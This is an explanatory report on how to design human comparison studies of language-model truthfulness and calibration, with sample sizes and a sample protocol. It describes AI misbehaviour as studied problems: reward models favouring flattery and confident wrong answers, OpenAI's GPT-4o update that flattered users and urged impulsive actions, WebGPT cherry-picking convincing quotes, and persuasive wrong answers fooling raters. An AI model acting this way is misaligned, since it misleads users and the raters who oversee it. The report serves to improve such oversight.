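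The bias has persisted in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent.

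Fein and colleagues partly corrected this without new human judgements. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. All five models then tended to favour direct wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where they did not. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent.

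The same approach gave less consistent results on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether it had picked the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Flattery was even harder to remove. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time, and the correction couldn't reduce this without also reducing useful agreement or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their results don't show how much of each bias a language model would acquire in training.

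### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in deployed products through user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

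OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and users who tried it in A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different groups of users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

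None of these signals was a paid pairwise comparison. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating one reply, usually about their own opinion or plan. An A/B test compares groups of users, who don't need to see both versions' answers to the same prompt. A paid rater sees two replies together and usually has no personal stake in whether either is flattering, so flattery should be less effective. This is only a difference of degree, since Anthropic's crowdworkers also leaned towards replies that validated the user. The GPT-4o case is direct evidence about rewarding users' approval, but only indirect evidence about training on comparisons by people outside the conversation.

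## How to design a comparison study of truthfulness and calibration

Many people judged OpenAI's GPT-4o update before its release, but their approval hid its sycophancy because no evaluation specifically tested for it. A study of truthfulness can fail in the same way if raters only say which answer they like. How much researchers can learn from the votes depends on what they ask, what they let raters see and how many pairs they collect.

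### What to ask

A comparison study that asks one overall question can still tell raters how to weigh truthfulness. In the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors that being truthful and harmless was more important than being helpful for most tasks. They defined a truthful output as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead. In one of their examples, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the output should reject the premise instead of replying that the reason is unclear.

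The instructions also made an exception for outputs that were much more helpful but only slightly less truthful or harmless. Contractors were to favour these unless they concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. This rule is sensible for choosing an assistant, but under it even a contractor who spots every error will sometimes vote for the less accurate answer. For example, a contractor could correctly prefer a full account of the Electoral College with one wrong date to a bare "270".

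Before ranking the outputs, contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each one, including whether it contained made-up information. On tasks where the output should use only the material supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model overall in 85 percent of comparisons with GPT-3, but a study that collected only preferences would have missed how often InstructGPT still made things up.

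A study of truthfulness should therefore ask about facts separately, and preferably put the overall question to different raters, as Hosking and colleagues did.

It is better to ask raters "Does this answer contain a false statement?" than to ask whether the answer is honest, because they can answer the first question without considering emotion or the author's intent. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS interviewed 20 people who had rated AI-written texts for honesty and comprehensibility. Forty-five percent had found it difficult to decide whether a text was honest. Some associated honesty with emotion, and some said they would need to know the author's intent.

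### Whether to compare or to score

Popp and colleagues mainly wanted to compare six evaluation methods. All the participants used the two qualitative methods, interviews and written comments, and the researchers assigned five people to each of the four quantitative methods. Everyone judged the same eight texts, two from each of four models. Three of the quantitative methods used ten criteria, while the fourth, picking the best and worst text, used only honesty and comprehensibility. The researchers then estimated how many people each quantitative method would need to tell the four models apart.

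| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Cost at €12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each text on a five-point scale | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Agree or disagree that a text meets each criterion | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Choose between two texts | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Pairwise comparison appears to take more than twenty times as much participant time as scoring. Much of the extra time came from the design, in which each person compared all 28 possible pairs on all ten criteria. This took 280 choices at about 13 seconds each, whereas scoring took 80 judgements at about 20 seconds each. A study of two models doesn't need every possible pair. The estimates of how many people each method needs are also uncertain, because the researchers extrapolated them from five participants per method.

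GPT-4 came first and Mistral last with all four quantitative methods, but the order of the two models in between varied. The results of all four methods also agreed well with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. The researchers had used the same measure to pick each model's worst text, so this agreement mainly confirms that people can recognise a bad answer.

In interviews, three of the five people who compared pairs said the work was tedious, and some said they had started to skim. People who skim are likely to miss factual errors, so a study of truthfulness should give each rater only a few pairs.

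### What evidence raters see

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, quote passages from the pages it visited and write an answer that referred to them. Contractors compared pairs of answers, shown with their quoted passages, on factual accuracy, coherence and usefulness. Nakano and colleagues argue that it is much easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and that this makes verdicts more accurate and consistent.

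In one test, contractors compared WebGPT's answers with answers people had written using the same browser, and preferred WebGPT's 56 percent of the time. In another, contractors compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted replies on a Reddit forum, and preferred WebGPT's 69 percent of the time. For this second test, the researchers removed all citations, hired new contractors and gave them minimal instructions, to get closer to the judgement of ordinary users. The difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of showing sources, because the comparison answers changed too. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the first test, partly because facts are hard to check without references, even with a search engine.

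Letting the model choose which passages to quote is a serious weakness. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking passages that contractors will find convincing. Even with quoted sources, contractors struggled to spot subtle inventions, so the study did not directly test whether WebGPT made fewer of them than GPT-3. Researchers could instead choose the passages themselves and show the same ones with both answers.

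A stronger form of help is to show raters the correct answer. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) did this to audit the automatic scoring in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, which tests whether misleading hints make AI models abandon correct answers. Raters saw a task, its reference answer and two anonymous responses. They put correctness first and considered length, fluency and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal. They could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge".

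Across 1,500 pairs, the raters' verdicts matched the automatic scoring 94.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.92). Agreement was 97 to 99.6 percent when raters judged responses to a single prompt, and 88 percent when they weighed several responses from each model together. Each pair had only one rater, so the audit doesn't show how much raters agreed with one another. It also doesn't show how well they would have done without the reference answer. But it is good evidence that pairwise choices can follow correctness closely when raters know the correct answer, at least when that answer is a letter, a number, or a yes or no.

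A program can score answers to questions like these. Showing raters a reference answer is more useful for long answers, which a program can't score by simply matching text.

### Time and search tools

Even careful readers can do badly under a tight time limit. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. People answered only half of the questions correctly under a strict time limit, compared with 93.5 percent without it. The gap is larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because the test's creators deliberately chose questions that are hard to answer by skimming.

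Crowdworkers could search the web in Hosking and colleagues' study but not in Sharma and colleagues'. Neither study varied time or tools while keeping the answers the same, so it is uncertain how much time and which tools raters should get. A pilot can settle the time limit for a particular set of questions by randomly assigning raters two, five or ten minutes and comparing their accuracy on items with known answers. Raters should also record the passage they based their verdict on, which discourages guessing and lets someone else check the verdict.

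### Experts or crowdworkers

Developers often hire specialists to compare answers in their fields. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, domain experts preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3 Opus in up to 82 percent of comparisons in law and 73 percent in finance. Accuracy is only one possible reason for these preferences.

Credentials also don't guarantee accurate checking. The specialists in *DeepFact* judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly in their own fields. Testing candidates on the task itself is more reliable. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how well their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text matched the researchers' own, with a flexible cutoff of 75 percent. A study of truthfulness would need to test fact-checking, which none of their criteria did.

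Suppose candidates judge 20 pairs with known answers and need 17 right to pass. A candidate who is right 85 percent of the time in the long run has about a 65 percent chance of passing, and one who is right 70 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance. The test excludes most weak raters but also rejects about a third of the good ones, so researchers need to invite more candidates than they intend to hire.

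### AI help for raters

An AI assistant can help raters find evidence they would have missed. In *DeepFact*, specialists raised their accuracy from 61 to 83 percent by correcting their verdicts after reviewing an AI agent's evidence, assuming they changed no correct verdicts to wrong ones. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the claims again, because the study had no comparison group that rechecked them without the agent's evidence.

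In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, raters approved more of a model's wrong answers after training had made its arguments more persuasive. Those arguments were part of the answers being rated, but an assistant that advises raters could mislead them in much the same way if it argues for a false claim.

Average accuracy can conceal this harm. Suppose raters working alone are right 70 percent of the time, both on items the assistant gets right and on items it gets wrong. With the assistant's help, they are right 90 percent of the time when it is right, but only 40 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the assistant is right on 80 percent of items, the raters' overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80 percent, but their accuracy on the items it gets wrong falls by 30 points. If the assistant makes the same mistakes as one of the models under test, raters will tend to excuse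 that model's errors.

A study that gives raters AI help should record each rater's verdict before and after they see it, and report accuracy separately for items where the assistant was right and where it was wrong. Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as another safeguard, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. This gives raters evidence to weigh against a persuasive falsehood, but they still have to decide which side is right.

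### Ties, "cannot judge" and answer order

Before the study, researchers need to decide how to count ties. Nakano and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, while *Llama 2* (2023) removed ties from comparisons judged by GPT-4 and divided wins by wins plus losses. With 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses, the first rule gives a win rate of 55 percent and the second gives 60 percent.

A study of truthfulness also needs to distinguish between two true answers, two false answers and two answers that the rater can't check, all of which a single "tie" button records as the same verdict. Sun and colleagues offered separate buttons for "tie", which raters chose for 36.5 percent of pairs, and "both bad / cannot judge", which they chose for 8.3 percent. The second button still mixes wrong answers with uncertain raters. Asking whether each answer contains a false statement, with "cannot tell" as an option,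 separates the two. It also gives an error rate for each model, which a win rate can't do, since two models that are always right and two that are always wrong could both split their wins 50-50.

If the answer order is random, a habit of choosing the left-hand answer won't systematically favour one model, but it will still pull the win rate toward 50 percent. If one vote in ten depends only on position, a true win rate of 60 percent appears as 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 59 percent. By the sample-size formula below, this raises the number of pairs needed from 196 to 242. Researchers can measure the habit if they record the order of each pair.

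### Matching length and tone

Comparing two models' natural answers shows how the models perform, but it mixes differences in accuracy with differences in length and tone. WebGPT's answers differed in style from the Reddit replies even after Nakano and colleagues removed the citations. Edited answers allow a cleaner test of the raters. For each question, a researcher can write a true answer and a false one that differ only in the fact stated, then add the same hedge to either.

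| True answer | False answer | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Whether raters recognise the error when tone gives no clue |
| Hedged | Plain | Whether they still choose the truth when the error sounds surer |
| Plain | Hedged | How much they gain when tone and truth point the same way |

The method described earlier gives d, the share of raters who catch the error, from the last two comparisons. If 30 percent catch it and the rest choose at random between answers with the same tone, the true answer should win 65 percent of the comparisons between plain answers.

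Telling a model to sound cautious is a riskier way to change the tone, because it can also change the content, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' sloe gin example. *Text Fact Transfer* (Balepur, Huang and Chang, 2023) describes a program that rewrites a text about one subject as a text about another by changing the facts and keeping the wording. It finds each fact by generating a question that the fact answers, then replaces the fact with the answer to the same question about the new subject. A similar program could plant errors in many answers, but editing by hand is probably more reliable for a few hundred pairs.

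Asking both models for answers of a certain length is safer than trimming the answers afterwards. To match the short answers TruthfulQA calls for, Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and then removed any unfinished sentence. This accidentally left 74 answers, about 3 percent, empty, and they counted as truthful but uninformative under the scoring rules.

### Items with known answers

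Questions with reference labels let researchers measure the models' accuracy directly and see how often raters choose the true answer.

Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes a test of 150 factual questions, many too obscure for a model to be likely to answer correctly. The scoring separated wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty, such as a model saying it isn't sure which city is Bolivia's fifth most populous. The Claude 3 card used the same three outcomes (correct, incorrect and unsure) on 100 obscure questions, of which Claude 3 Opus answered 46.5 percent correctly. It also included about 60 easier questions to check that the models weren't just declining to answer. A set of known-answer items needs both hard and easy questions, because a model that always says "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer. The three outcomes don't measure calibration, and Anthropic acknowledges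 that an explicitly hedged wrong answer may be acceptable.

Researchers can measure raters' accuracy by hiding pairs with known answers among the ordinary ones. The hidden pairs should cover the same subjects and look the same as the others, or raters may recognise them and take more care. With only 20 hidden pairs, a rater who gets 14 right could have a true accuracy from about 46 to 88 percent, though the group's average is much more precise.

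It also helps to include a model that should lose. In the comparison for the Claude 3 model card, crowdworkers tried to get models to say something false or harmful, and the more honest or less harmful response won. One of the models was trained only to be helpful, without Anthropic's usual training for honesty and harmlessness. If raters can't tell such a model from the others, either the test is insensitive or the extra training made no difference. Items with known answers can show which explanation is right.

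### Testing calibration through readers' forecasts

Calibration needs a different task, because even perfect judges can favour the overconfident model when they compare single answers, as the example with Brier scores showed. Raters could instead see ten or more answers from each model, marked to show which claims proved true, and choose the model whose stated confidence was the better guide to the truth. But a computer can score marked answers more accurately than a person can. People are more useful for judging how much certainty the wording conveys.

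*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts. It tests for this in four steps.

1. The researchers take a question with a known answer and turn it into an open request, such as to write a paragraph about the subject.
2. The model writes the paragraph, which may contain several claims with different degrees of certainty.
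3. A reader sees the original question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The instructions tell readers to ignore what they already know.
4. The researchers calculate the expected calibration error of the forecasts, using the probability of each reader's favoured answer as the confidence.

Suppose readers make 100 forecasts. They make 60 with 90 percent confidence and get 45 right (75 percent). They make the other 40 with 60 percent confidence and get 24 right (60 percent). The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points, all of it from the forecasts made with 90 percent confidence.

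Band and colleagues used this idea to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They first sampled many answers to each request and had another model summarise them, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. They trained Llama to write such summaries, then trained it further on new requests, rewarding it more when a simulated reader gave the correct answer a higher probability. With human readers, its calibration error was significantly lower than that of versions trained for factual accuracy, and its accuracy was at least as good. With a simulated reader, its calibration error was comparable to GPT-4's, although it got far more facts wrong than GPT-4 did.

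The training reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. This doesn't work for scoring people, because a reader who gives the correct answer a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty, which makes the average infinite. The Brier score avoids this problem.

A low calibration error can also be uninformative. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and leaves every reader 60 percent sure of each claim, the error is zero, but readers can't tell its true claims from its false ones. Band and colleagues therefore also plotted confidence against accuracy to check that forecasts covered a wide range. Reporting the Brier score also helps, because the score improves when readers can tell reliable claims from doubtful ones.

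Fixed questions also make it harder for a model to raise its score by being vague. When Band and colleagues instead scored the individual claims in short biographies, their models became more accurate partly by making less precise claims. For example, a claim that someone had a profound influence on racing cars is easy to get right but doesn't help a reader who has to name that person's employer.

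The result depends on who the readers are. If German and Japanese readers take the same hedge to mean different probabilities, a model can be calibrated for one group but not the other. Readers also can't fully ignore what they already know. A control group that sees only the questions shows how much of the readers' accuracy comes from their own knowledge, and obscure questions keep that share small.

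### How many pairs are enough

To detect a win rate p that differs from 50 percent, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

independent pairs. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a win rate of 55 percent, n is 784, and for 60 percent it is 196.

A rater's judgements are not independent, because the same habits affect all of them. If each rater makes m judgements, and any two of one rater's judgements have a correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a study that would need 784 pairs if judgements were independent needs about 1,530, which takes 77 raters.

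The same formula applies when several people judge one question. If five raters judge each of 200 questions and their verdicts on the same question correlate at 0.3, the 1,000 judgements provide about as much information as 455 independent ones. Extra questions therefore usually add more information than extra raters per question. Rankings can inflate the apparent sample size even more. To supply training data, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person's reading of one prompt.

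Mistakes by raters have a larger effect. If raters identify the more truthful answer with probability a, and their mistakes favour neither model, then

observed win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 0.5)

If raters are right 70 percent of the time, a true win rate of 60 percent appears as 54 percent. The table gives the number of independent pairs needed.

| True win rate | Raters always right | Right 85% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
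|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 784 | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| 60% | 196 | 400 | 1,225 |
| 70% | 49 | 100 | 307 |

Raising raters' accuracy from 70 to 85 percent cuts the required sample size by about two-thirds. If extra time or better sources achieve this, they are worth paying for as long as each verdict costs no more than three times as much.

A larger sample doesn't help when raters' mistakes favour one model. Suppose two models are equally truthful, so each gives the more truthful answer in half the pairs, but one hedges more. Raters recognise the more truthful answer 85 percent of the time when it comes from the confident model, but only 65 percent when it comes from the hedging model, wrongly preferring the confident model in the other 35 percent. The confident model then wins 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 60 percent of comparisons. With thousands of pairs, this false difference would look highly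 significant. The best protection is to include hidden pairs with different combinations of truth and tone.

The sample size for calibration depends on how large a difference the study needs to detect. Suppose two models make the same claims, 70 percent of them true. One labels every claim "70% sure", and the other overstates its confidence by a fixed amount g. If readers take these numbers literally, a question-by-question comparison of Brier scores needs about 6.6 / g² questions to detect the difference. That is about 105 questions if the overconfident model's label is "95% sure", and about 660 if it is "80% sure". These are minimum figures because real readers vary in how they interpret words.

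### A sample protocol

The following study compares two models, A and B, on truthfulness and on how well their wording guides readers. If raters are right 85 percent of the time, detecting a true win rate of 60 percent takes 400 independent pairs. Allowing for 20 judgements per rater raises this to 780, and allowing for about 35 percent of pairs to produce no winner raises it to 1,200.

1. Collect 1,200 factual questions that people have really asked. Ask both models for answers of about 150 words under the same instructions, and remove the models' names and any decorative formatting.

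2. Write 60 hidden test pairs on similar questions and have two subject experts confirm which answer is true. In 20 pairs both answers are plain, in 20 only the true answer is hedged, and in 20 only the false answer is hedged.

3. Recruit 60 raters who get at least 17 out of 20 right on a separate set of known-answer pairs.

4. Give each rater 28 pairs over several sessions: 20 new pairs, two that another rater also judges, and six hidden test pairs, two of each kind. Randomise the order of the pairs and which answer appears on the left. Raters have up to ten minutes per pair and may use a search engine, but not an AI assistant. The whole task takes at most 280 hours.

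5. For each answer, ask "Does this contain a false statement?", with the options yes, no and cannot tell. Raters who choose "yes" mark the statement and paste in the evidence. Then ask "Which answer is more truthful?", with the options A, B, both equally true, both equally false and cannot tell.

6. Show the same 1,200 pairs to a second group of 60 people, without search tools, and ask only which answer they would rather receive.

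7. For calibration, take 700 obscure questions with known short answers and have each model write a paragraph for each. New readers see one paragraph per question, half of them from each model, then name the likeliest answer and say how probable it is. Another group sees only the questions.

8. Calculate A's share of the pairs in which the first group chose a winner. Use the 360 verdicts on hidden pairs to estimate the raters' accuracy, and correct the win rate for it. If A wins 57 percent and raters are right 85 percent of the time, the corrected figure is 60 percent. The accuracy estimate has a margin of about four points, which alone moves the result between 59 and 61 percent. If accuracy differs between the three kinds of hidden pair and one model hedges more than the other, don't apply a single correction. Estimate the win rate separately for pairs with similar and different tones.

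9. Compare the models' average Brier scores on the readers' forecasts, and plot confidence against accuracy for each model.

10. Publish the full table of verdicts, the instructions, the rule for ties, the raters' accuracy on the hidden pairs and the agreement on the 120 pairs that two people judged. Report the second group's preferences beside the first group's verdicts, including how often the second group preferred an answer that the first had judged less truthful.
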